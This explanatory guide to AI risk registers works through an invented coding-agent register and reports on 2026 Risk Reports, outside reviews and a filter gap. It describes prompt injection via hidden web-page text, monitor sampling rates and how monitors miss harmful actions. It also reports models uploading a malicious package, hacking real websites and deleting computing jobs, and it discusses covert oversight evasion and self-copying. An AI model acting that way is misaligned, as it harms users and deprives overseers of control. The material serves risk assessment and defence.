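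### Six entries for one agent

The company meets on 1 September to decide whether to launch version 2.0. Its register has six entries, all with invented figures. The assessors have filled in the first table. Unless marked otherwise, the estimates are for the limited release to 5,000 businesses.

| Entry | Harm scenario | Severity | Inherent risk | Mitigations, status and evidence | Residual risk |
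|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaked secrets | Hidden text on a web page makes the agent send a user's passwords to a stranger | Usually a few hours' work to replace the passwords; at worst, about $1 million for one customer | 20 to 100 leaks a month | Filter on web text: verified, stopped about 90% of attacks on 2,000 test pages | 2 to 10 leaks a month |
| 2. Biological weapons | A user gets help with a step in making a dangerous virus and releases it | Thousands of deaths or more | Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000 a year | Filter on dangerous biology: verified by outside experts. Identity checks: verified by an audit of sign-ups | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 a year, by expert judgment |
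| 3. Deleted data | The agent runs a command that deletes files outside the folders the user authorised | Loss of a customer's main database, up to $5 million | 5 to 20 deletions a month | Block on commands outside authorised folders: in place, no test yet | Unknown; assume 5 to 20 a month |
| 4. Medical answers | A user asks about a drug dose, gets a wrong answer and acts on it | One death | 1% to 5% chance a year of a serious injury or death | Agent refers medical questions to a doctor or pharmacist: verified on 1,000 questions | 0.1% to 1% chance a year |
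| 5. Fraud | A criminal uses the agent to build fake banking sites | Up to $2 million in losses per campaign | 20 to 60 campaigns a year if anyone can sign up | Identity checks: verified by the same audit. Fraud monitoring for public accounts: planned | 0 to 1 campaign a year among checked businesses; 20 to 60 in a public release |
| 6. Cooperating agents | Several agents share a task and pass on an error or a hidden instruction that none of them catches | Unknown | Unknown | None | None from this feature while it is off |

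The second table records the decisions. A real register would give people's names as well as their job titles.

| Entry | Risk owner | Disposition | Approver | Release condition | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaked secrets | Head of agent security | Accept with conditions | Chief product officer | Withdraw browsing if leaks exceed 10 in any month | 1 October |
| 2. Biological weapons | Head of biosecurity | Accept with conditions | Chief executive | Filter runs on all traffic; the agent goes offline whenever it does not | 1 October |
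| 3. Deleted data | Head of command tools | Block release | Chief product officer | Block stops every one of 1,000 attempts to delete test files outside the authorised folders | 15 September |
| 4. Medical answers | Head of answer quality | Accept | Chief product officer | None | 1 March |
| 5. Fraud | Head of fraud prevention | Accept with conditions | Chief product officer | Checked businesses only | 1 December |
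| 6. Cooperating agents | Head of agent research | Avoid by removing the feature | Chief product officer | Company's servers reject messages between agents | 1 March, or before anyone turns the feature on |

The condition on leaked secrets sets its limit at the top of the estimated range, so the chief product officer accepts no more leaks than the assessors predicted. This limit is fairly cautious. If the true average were 10 leaks a month and they happened independently, the count would exceed 10 by chance in about four months out of ten, and the company might withdraw browsing even though the estimate was right. The company might also keep browsing available when leaks exceed the limit, because it can count only the leaks it discovers. If it finds half of them, a count of 8 means that about 16 occurred, so the owner needs to know how many leaks go unnoticed. The approver should also consider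 the total over a longer period, since 10 a month is 120 a year, which she may find harder to accept.

The biological risk goes to the chief executive because it is by far the most severe, even though its estimated probability is tiny. The estimate spans a factor of 100 and comes from expert judgment, so the chief executive is also accepting that the experts may be wrong.

The deletion safeguard may work perfectly, but nobody has tested it, so the assessors record the inherent risk as the residual risk. If they had assumed that the safeguard would stop 90% of deletions, the entry would have shown 0.5 to 2 deletions a month, and the chief product officer might have accepted an estimate based on a guess.

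She accepts the medical risk without conditions because few people ask a coding agent about drug doses and the referral worked in testing. The entry keeps its review date because the severity is still one death and customers might start using the agent in clinics.

Her acceptance of the fraud risk doesn't extend to a public launch, which would call for a different decision. Identity checks make fraud unlikely among the 5,000 businesses, but anyone could sign up after a public launch, and the monitoring for public accounts is only planned.

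Nobody knows how cooperating agents would behave, so the company switches off the feature that connects them. A warning in the manual would not be enough, because customers could ignore it. NIST advises organisations to take account of the opportunities they lose when they avoid a risk, and here the company loses some sales to customers who wanted several agents to share a large project.

### How six entries become one decision

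One blocking entry is enough to stop the release, so the decision on 1 September is not to release the model. The company can't average the six dispositions or count how many entries look acceptable, because good results on medical answers don't help a customer who loses their database.

The other entries determine what the company may release once the block is lifted. The fraud entry restricts the whole product to checked businesses, because anyone who can use the agent for programming can also use it to build a fake banking site. Switching off cooperation between agents removes one feature. The entries on leaked secrets and biological weapons add conditions that must continue to hold after launch, and the medical entry adds none. The decision record would read:

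> The decision is no-go for now, with a limited release once entry 3 passes its test. That release makes version 2.0 available only to checked businesses, with cooperation between agents switched off. The conditions in entries 1 and 2 apply from the first day.

This is more useful to the engineers than a plain refusal, because they know which test to run and the chief product officer set the pass mark before seeing any results. If the block stops all 1,000 attempts, the assessors replace the assumed 5 to 20 deletions a month with an estimate based on the test. The chief product officer then changes the disposition of entry 3 and signs a new decision. If any deletion gets through, the release stays blocked while the engineers fix the fault and run the test again.

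Before they start, someone should read the entries together, because one risk can trigger another. In NIST's example, a company that lists a website outage and a help-desk outage separately may also need an entry for both happening at once. The first and third entries in the agent's register could combine in this way if the agent followed a command hidden on a web page and deleted a customer's database. The deletion test should therefore include commands planted on web pages. If it covered only the agent's own mistakes, the agent could pass and the company could launch it without knowing whether a stranger could use it to delete customers' data.

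## How is residual risk estimated, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

Assessors can estimate the residual risk of a common harm by multiplying three numbers:

expected harms = exposures × chance of success × share that passes the safeguards

For the coding agent's leaked passwords, an exposure is one occasion on which the agent opens a web page with hidden instructions to steal them. The company expects about a million browsing tasks a month. If one task in a thousand leads to such a page, the agent meets 1,000 hostile pages a month. With the safeguards switched off, testers find that it obeys 20% of them:

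1,000 × 0.20 = 200 leaks a month

The company has two safeguards. A filter removes suspicious text before the agent reads it, and special training makes the agent ignore instructions from web pages. Each stops 90% of attacks when testers try it alone. The filter therefore lets through 20 of the 200 attacks, and if the training stops 90% of those, two succeed:

200 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 2 leaks a month

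This sum assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so that an attack that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to fool the trained agent. That is often wrong, because an instruction that reads like ordinary text may escape both. If the training stops only half of what passes the filter, the result is five times higher:

200 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 10 leaks a month

Each safeguard still stops 90% of attacks when tested alone, so the company can't determine from separate tests which answer is right. Testers have to run the safeguards together, or try the training on the attacks that beat the filter. The register's range of 2 to 10 leaks comes from this uncertainty. Its inherent risk estimate of 20 to 100 leaks leaves out only the filter, because the training counts as part of the agent.

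The number of exposures is usually the least reliable figure, because it depends on what attackers decide to do. Methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities vary with the prompts and tools that people give them. If one task in 200 leads to a hostile page, the estimate rises to between 10 and 50 leaks a month. Errors in the three numbers also multiply, so if each is half its true value, the estimate is too low by a factor of eight.

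### What a clean test can prove

Testers now collect 300 attacks that work on the unprotected agent and run them against both safeguards. None succeeds. Recording the residual risk as zero would still be a mistake, because a safeguard that fails on average once in 200 attacks would often pass the same test.

If there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For a test of 300 attacks, that limit is 1%. At that rate, each attack would have a 99% chance of being stopped, so the chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make stopping them all even less likely.

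Without safeguards, 200 attacks a month would succeed, so a 1% limit allows up to 2 leaks a month. A perfect test result is therefore consistent with the lower estimate in the register. The testers would need 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.2 leaks a month. A single failure in the original 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, or roughly 3 leaks a month.

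The assessors must also apply the percentage to the right total. If the testers had used ordinary hostile pages, most of which would have failed anyway, the 1% would apply to all 1,000 exposures and the limit would be 10 leaks.

The trials must also be independent. If the 300 attacks are minor variations on ten tricks, the company may in effect have run only ten trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

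Even 300 independent trials provide little reassurance if real attacks differ from the ones tested. The 95% confidence level accounts only for bad luck in drawing the sample, not for a kind of attack that no tester thought of. Real attackers also learn. Someone whose method works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and can then share whatever worked. If 20 of the 200 attacks use a method that always beats both safeguards, all 20 succeed. At a 1% failure rate, the other 180 add about two more, for a total of about 22 leaks instead of 2.

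The average rate at which safeguards stop misuse is a poor measure of protection against determined people. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic instead considered in its February 2026 Risk Report whether a highly effective "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards across many questions, was publicly known, and how quickly staff could fix one. It also pays outsiders to find such techniques. This approach gives better evidence about attackers who adapt, though failing to find a technique doesn't prove that nobody has one.

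An AI agent can behave differently in a test than in real use. In September 2026 Anthropic described an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's written reasoning to predict whether it would behave the same way when the consequences were real.

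### Harms too rare to count

Nobody can measure the chance of a biological catastrophe by waiting for several to occur. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 years without one to show, with 95% confidence, that the annual chance is below 1 in 100,000. Three years without one would rule out only an annual chance above 63%.

Assessors instead divide the path to the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. For the coding agent, they might assume one serious attempt every ten years, a 1% chance that it gets past the filter, and a 0.1% chance that the person completes everything else:

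0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 1 million a year

Testers can measure parts of this estimate, such as how often the filter blocks dangerous questions. Estimates of how many people would try, and how many could finish the laboratory work, rest mostly on expert judgment. If each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the risk could be anywhere between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 1,000. The register's range for this risk, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, is much narrower, which is justified only if the experts are more accurate than this or their errors partly cancel out.

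The approver should treat the result as a structured opinion. The calculation is still worth doing, because a reviewer who thinks attempts are more frequent can raise the assumed frequency and see how much the result changes.

### What verbal ratings hide

Many organisations avoid such numbers by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as "medium" or "high". A matrix is quick to use, and people can complete it with only a rough idea of the risk.

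Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, set out the drawbacks in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and it can even give the higher rating to the smaller risk. In an invented matrix, a risk is "high" if it has at least a 10% chance a year and would cost at least $1 million, and "medium" if it meets only one of these tests. The company compares two risks:

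| Risk | Chance a year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake banking site | 11% | $1.1 million | High | $121,000 |
| Deleted database | 9% | $9 million | Medium | $810,000 |

The company would deal with the fake banking site first, although the deleted database has almost seven times the expected loss. Cox found that risk matrices do worst when more severe risks are less likely, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks often follow this pattern, with frequent mild harms and rare catastrophes.

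A phrase such as "very low" has a similar problem even without a matrix, since one reader may take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 1 million. Anthropic's summary table of ratings in February gave no probabilities. For sabotage by its own models, the company said it was prioritising cases that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more. How much risk such an increase adds depends on the original chance. A 50% increase adds 1 in 200 if the original chance is 1%, but only 1 in 20,000 if it is 0.01%.

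A precise figure such as "a 0.37% chance" may inspire more confidence than a guess deserves. Describing the risk in words avoids this, but so does a wide range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100", which an approver can also compare with a limit.

### Adding up unlike risks

An approver has to judge the whole product, and small risks can add up to a large one. If a product has 100 independent risks, each with a 1% chance of happening in a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen that year. A company that accepts every risk of 1% or less could approve all 100 without noticing the combined risk.

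Risks are harder to add when the harms differ in kind. The register lists a 0.1% to 1% chance a year that someone is seriously injured or dies after following the agent's medical advice. If every such case were a death, that would be 0.001 to 0.01 expected deaths a year. If a biological attack killed 10,000 people, the register's estimate for that risk would be 0.001 to 0.1 expected deaths a year. Both ranges start at 0.001, yet few people would consider a small chance of one death equivalent to a much smaller chance of 10,000 deaths. Adding stolen passwords to the total would also require putting a monetary value on a human life.

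There is no agreed way to combine different harms into one figure. Anthropic assessed four threats separately in its February report and rated the risk from each as low. It then concluded that its continued development and deployment passed "a societal cost-benefit test". That conclusion depends on how much weight the company gives to each harm and benefit, so another company could accept all four ratings and reach a different one.

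The four threats also overlap. Sabotage is dangerous largely because it makes other catastrophes more likely, so adding all four could count some harm twice. But an overall assessment leaves out any threat that isn't on the list. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found it odd that the August edition didn't include cyberattacks among its main threats.

The total also depends on whether a company counts only the risk its own model adds or the combined risk from all developers' models. If criminals could get the same help from five companies, each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, even if the combined risk were unacceptable. Anthropic therefore also assesses what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

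The safest approach for a release decision is to add risks only when they involve the same kind of harm, and to set a separate limit for each kind.

### Thresholds in place of estimates

AI companies have often relied on capability thresholds instead of estimating risk. For example, testers can check before release whether a model gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, without knowing how many people might misuse it.

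Capability is only one part of risk. A model gets the same result on a capability test whether it is released to 5,000 vetted businesses or to everyone, although the public release is riskier. A capability threshold can replace a risk estimate only if someone has already estimated the risk that remains with the required safeguards and judged it acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns more generally that new AI safety practices are often inconsistent with established risk management and may undermine it.

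Thresholds also depend on tests that can become too easy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, a powerful internal model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements in capability. Results also depend on which test is used. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

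A company can also change the threshold. In the August report, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons to cover only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. thezvi considered this a reasonable main scenario but worried that it left out other routes to a weapon. He also expects companies to revise a threshold or find a way around it when a model crosses it but seems harmless. A revision may correct a badly written threshold, but if it comes just as a model is about to cross the old one, outsiders can't easily tell whether the evidence or the launch date prompted it.

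### Anthropic's ratings in February and August 2026

Anthropic's two Risk Reports give verbal ratings for the main threats. February's come from the company's own summary, and August's from published accounts of the second report:

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (called sabotage in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
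| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Raised retroactively, but no higher than low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Apparently unchanged |

The rating for known weapons changed after Anthropic discovered the eleven-month gap in its filters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The article says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but it was "very low" in February's table, so that rating rose as well.

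In April, Anthropic kept its misalignment risk rating at "very low" after assessing a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but considered the risk higher than before. In August, it raised the rating to "low". It believed that its arguments still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. Axios reported that the company cited recent cyber incidents.

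The August argument uses a formula much like the one for leaked passwords. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

It then adds the results for three kinds of misalignment. *Known* misalignment is misalignment that the company has reason to believe exists. *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, and *unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic judged the pervasive kind very unlikely. It considered the expected harm from the context-dependent kind low, but was less confident in that judgement.

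As with the filter and the training, the factors may not be independent. In an invented example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has a severe, pervasive flaw, and monitoring would normally prevent 90% of the harm. Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by the remaining 10% gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of unmitigated harm. But if the flaw has gone unnoticed, the monitoring has probably already failed, and the true figure may be closer to 1 in 1,000. thezvi makes this objection to Anthropic's claim that it would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate such harm.

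Anthropic recognises that many of its arguments similarly depend on its first claim, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for evading oversight. If that claim is false, several others fail too. Anthropic acknowledges that it might be wrong about these capabilities, which would by their nature be hard to detect.

This helps to explain how a rating can rise while the argument for the lower one still seems sound. Suppose a company is 90% confident in an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, but thinks the chance would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument were wrong:

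0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109

The combined chance is about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the estimate based on the argument alone. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. With numbers like these, calling the higher rating cautious understates the case for it, because it is also the more accurate rating.

Anthropic also had a more basic reason to rate the overall risk "low". It gave the same rating to the risk that a person or another AI would deliberately engineer misalignment into a model, and thezvi points out that the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

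The cyber incidents gave Anthropic good reason to doubt its monitoring. According to thezvi, an evaluation gave models unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered the incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. The argument for low risk assumes that a misaligned model would probably have to make several attempts and that staff would notice at least one. Monitoring missed harmful actions in these incidents, but that assumption could still hold for a catastrophic plan, which might need many more steps.

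thezvi is also sceptical of Anthropic's list of eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic argues that the list is sufficient. thezvi replies that showing that the company has dealt with eight dangers says little about a ninth if it designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. The same applies to the password filter, which should face attacks that its designers have never seen.

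### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers can test the reasoning behind a rating, and METR has done this several times for Anthropic. It reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

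METR was much more critical of the February assessment of automated research. The threat is that AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power, or that models with dangerous goals could themselves cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic gave this risk the most reassuring rating in the report, "very low", without the "but not negligible" it added for sabotage. Yet the explanation was one of the shortest, at about five pages compared with 45 for sabotage.

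METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the finding lacked adequate support, mainly because it rested largely on a survey of 16 staff. METR had examined non-public material as well as the published text, and it did not withdraw this verdict when it updated the review to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make. The sample was small, and colleagues who use the same model for similar work may also share the same blind spots, so asking 50 more of them might not help much. METR's conclusion concerns the quality of the argument and doesn't imply that the risk was high.

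In another review in the autumn, METR questioned the Risk Report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's summary. These findings are compatible because a reviewer can reach the company's conclusion from other evidence. In that case, the agreement supports the rating more than the method, and Anthropic would still need a better method for its next model.

Such a rating can quickly become outdated, as recent evidence on automated research shows. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that its models remained below the threshold for additional safeguards, as Webull reported. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October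 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this figure too.

METR was wary of staff opinion here as well. In informal polls in October, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if coding takes a third of a project and everything else takes as long as before, coding 12 times faster makes the whole project only 1.4 times faster.

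thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study and Anthropic's policy that the company had probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't easily check her conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. That may be justified, but readers who previously relied on Anthropic's judgment must now rely on METR's. GovAI, a research group, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Risk Reports are valuable for transparency even though they still depend largely on self-reporting.

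The August Risk Report appears to be the latest, and Anthropic's schedule requires another by mid-February 2027. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 5 November Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a separate analysis "in the coming weeks" of how fast the company's AI development is progressing, including where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

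## When may a risk be called mitigated?

Every estimate of residual risk depends on what the assessors believe about the safeguards, and the word "mitigated" doesn't make that belief clear. An engineer who writes it next to a risk may mean that the team has planned a safeguard, that the safeguard exists, that a test has shown it to work, or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose the coding agent's register marked the risk of deleted data only as "Mitigated". The head of command tools wrote this because his team had installed the block on commands outside authorised folders. A tester assumes that a colleague has tried the block, and the chief product officer concludes that she has nothing left to decide. Nobody has lied, but the block is untested and customers could still lose their databases.

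Whether a safeguard is planned, installed or tested is a fact about the safeguard, and an engineer can check it. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a decision, which only someone with the authority to accept the risk can make. The register therefore needs one column for the mitigation status and another for the disposition. A good status doesn't guarantee a favourable decision, as these invented cases show:

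| Risk | Mitigation status | Disposition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks passwords from a small firm | Filter verified at 90% | Accept with conditions | The firm can replace its passwords in an afternoon |
| The agent leaks passwords from a power station | Filter verified at 90% | Block release | One leak in ten is too many when the harm is so severe |
| The agent formats a report badly | Fix planned | Accept | The harm is trivial even without the fix |

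With a single column, the power station's entry would read "mitigated" based on the same filter test as the small firm's entry. Separate columns also let engineers update the status on the day a test fails, while the disposition stays the same until the approver makes a new decision.

### Four statuses and the evidence for them

The following scheme is an illustration, not an industry standard. It has four statuses, each of which limits what assessors may assume about a safeguard.

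| Status | Evidence required | Effect on the residual risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A description of the safeguard, a named owner and a completion date | None |
| In place | Proof that the safeguard runs on every route to the model | None until someone tests it |
| Verified | A test by someone other than the builder, followed by continuing checks | Lower, by as much as the test supports |
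| Lapsed | Any event that makes the earlier evidence out of date | None until someone repeats the relevant check |

A plan needs an owner and a date so that someone can notice when it is late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a classifier that the company plans to deploy soon and controls, still being built, to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. A register would list both as planned and replace "soon" with a date. The post also reports that Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. A register could list that monitoring as in place once someone had confirmed the coverage.

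To show that a safeguard is in place, its owner must first list the routes by which a request can reach the model. The coding agent's routes might include the website, the programming interface that businesses use, resellers' cloud services, staff tools and the platforms on which contractors test it. The owner then sends a harmless test request along each route and confirms that the safeguard examines it. The list should also include deliberate exemptions. Anthropic, for example, exempts some users from the output restrictions imposed by its biological and chemical weapons classifiers. Such an exemption may be sensible, but the assessors have to estimate the risk from those users without treating the classifiers as a safeguard.

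Partial coverage should appear as a figure. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's internal monitors examines 25% of the potentially consequential actions that models take through the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Suppose a harmful plan unfolds over ten actions and the monitor samples each one independently. The chance that it examines at least one is:

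1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94% at the higher rate

1 − 0.998¹⁰ = 2% at the lower rate

All the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating happened in the traffic with the 0.2% rate. An approver who saw the monitor listed only as "in place" in a register would have no reason to expect its protection to differ so much across traffic.

Someone who did not build the safeguard needs to verify it, because builders tend to test for the failures they had in mind when they designed it. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic considered none of them as severe as the weaknesses it already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news and then changed his mind, which seems right, since it means Anthropic already knew of worse problems.

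A safeguard with known weaknesses can still count as verified if the register records exactly what the test established. For example, the entry could read "Stops at least 90% of hidden instructions on English web pages" rather than "Protects against hidden instructions", which is too broad for any test to confirm. A tester can confirm the narrower claim, and the approver can see that it doesn't cover pages in other languages.

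The test must also cover the whole safeguard. Anthropic's monitoring has a first stage that flags suspicious behaviour and a second that removes false alarms before staff see them. According to thezvi, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it discarded most of the genuine ones. If the first stage of a safeguard catches 90% of harmful actions and the second keeps 40% of those, staff see only 36% of harmful actions. Testing the first stage alone would give a figure of 90%, which is two and a half times the actual rate.

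After the test, regular checks show whether the safeguard is still running. The owner can repeat the harmless requests every day and compare the number of requests that reach the model with the number the safeguard examines. Counting alerts is a poor substitute, because a filter that raises none for a month may have had nothing to catch, or someone may have switched it off.

### What makes a status lapse

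A status lapses when the evidence for it no longer applies. The safeguard may still work perfectly, but the company has lost its grounds for relying on it. These events should cause a lapse:

- **A new model version.** Training that taught the old version to ignore hidden instructions may be less effective in the new one.
- **A new tool.** If the coding agent gains the ability to send email, a test of its file commands doesn't cover data that it might send to a stranger.
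- **A new route or group of users.** For a few days after the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5, a bug on one of the services that offered it weakened a defence against people who copy a model by training another on its output, ai.rud.is reports.
- **A change to the safeguard.** Engineers who adjust a filter to reduce false alarms may also make it miss more attacks.
- **A bypass.** One successful method is enough, because attackers can share it.
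- **A monitoring failure.** Anthropic learned about one group of unmonitored agents only when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record with which to confirm this.
- **A missed check.** If the monthly test doesn't happen, the status should lapse without anyone having to argue for it.

Engineers can avoid a lapse by testing a change before they deploy it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an example. The company wanted its biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests, so it rewrote the rules on permitted content and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier and verified that the new version would still generally block harmful requests and "dual-use" research, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications.

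That is the right sequence, though the illustrative scheme would require more. Expert comments on the rules are not a test of the classifier, and an approver cannot compare "generally" with the old failure rate. The rate matters especially here because a classifier that lets more requests through can easily let through more dangerous ones.

A company can apply these strict rules to an AI product that changes often by running a short automated test after every update and saving the full test for new models, new tools and any update that changes the short test's results. If every weekly update to the coding agent instead made all six of its register entries lapse, the owners would face 312 lapses a year and would soon start restoring statuses without checking them. The company should decide which changes require the full test before anyone is waiting to launch one of them.

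### How the US military and federal agencies do it

The illustrative scheme borrows from two older ones. Under MIL-STD-882E, the current edition of the US military's system safety standard, staff track each hazard throughout the equipment's life in a database called a hazard tracking system. They record the possible safeguards, the ones they selected, the hazard's status, the verification that the risk has fallen, and the formal acceptance of the remaining risk. Because verification and acceptance are separate entries, an engineer can update the verification without appearing to accept the risk.

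Engineers first estimate how far each possible safeguard would reduce the risk. They then install the ones they choose and check them through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. Someone accepts the remaining risk only after these checks.

Besides the target risk, engineers record the *initial* risk, which is their first assessment, and the *event* risk. Event risk is the risk of a particular activity, such as a test flight, given the state of the hardware and software at the time. Of the three, it is the closest to what an AI company's approver needs on launch day.

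MIL-STD-882E requires staff to keep looking for hazards after the equipment enters service and to consider changes in its hardware, software, users and missions. If a known hazard turns out to be riskier than they thought, someone must formally accept the higher risk. The standard has no status called "lapsed", and its approach works well when an aircraft's software changes a few times a year. An AI company that changes its product every week needs automatic lapses more, because it can't hold a safety review for each change.

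The second scheme comes from computer security. Before a US federal agency starts using an information system, assessors test its security controls. Staff then write a *plan of action and milestones*, which lists the weaknesses that need correction, along with the work and resources required, the intermediate steps and the completion dates. The official who authorises the system sees the plan and the test results, and can allow the system to run while some of the weaknesses are still uncorrected.

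In 2001, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that included two rules worth copying. Staff could mark an item "completed" only after they had fully resolved the weakness and tested the correction. They also had to keep the original completion date and record any delay separately. An approver who can see that a filter has missed its date twice has good reason to doubt the third date. If the register showed only the latest date, the work would appear to be on schedule.

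A plan of action is less useful for safeguards that already work, because it is essentially a list of repairs. NIST's guidance also lets staff leave out a weakness that the authorising official has accepted. A weakness may therefore be missing because somebody fixed it or because the official accepted it, and the reader has to consult other documents to find out which. A release register should keep entries for both fixed and accepted weaknesses.

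Agencies must update the plan when audits or continuous monitoring reveal new problems, and military engineers record new hazards as they find them. But neither scheme can track a weakness that no one has found.

### The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters

For almost a year, Anthropic missed a gap in its biological weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap dated from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these classifiers. The Next Web gives the fullest account of what Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report.

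The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so exchanges that the classifiers would have flagged triggered no alert and reached no reviewer. The gap affected an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even people seeking known types of chemical or biological weapons. It also wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have found work at one of these vendors.

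Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its February Risk Report. Neither Clubic nor The Next Web explains how Anthropic found it. Knowing this would help outsiders judge the company's other safeguards, because a scheduled check that found the problem late is more reassuring than a discovery by chance.

To search for misuse, Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, examine what people had written during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

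This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but the review covered only transcripts that Anthropic had retained, according to ai.rud.is, and Sonnet 5 may have missed some dangerous ones. Staff also read only a random sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. They found nothing concerning, but that result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as 34 concerning transcripts among the other 348. There is no particular reason to think the number was that high, but if a malicious contractor had a red-teaming job, their transcripts would have been in the group that staff only sampled.

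Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, because most of the conversations were short and it believes meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. It still retroactively raised February's rating from "very low" to "low", though Clubic reports the new rating as "low but not negligible".

A higher rating makes sense even if the search found no harm. Anthropic acknowledged that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and concluded that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Fixing this one gap therefore doesn't fully restore confidence.

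The statuses in the illustrative scheme would have helped only if staff had used the right evidence for them:

| Check | Would it have found the gap? |
|---|---|
| Test how accurately the classifiers recognise dangerous requests | No. They could pass easily and still be switched off on these platforms |
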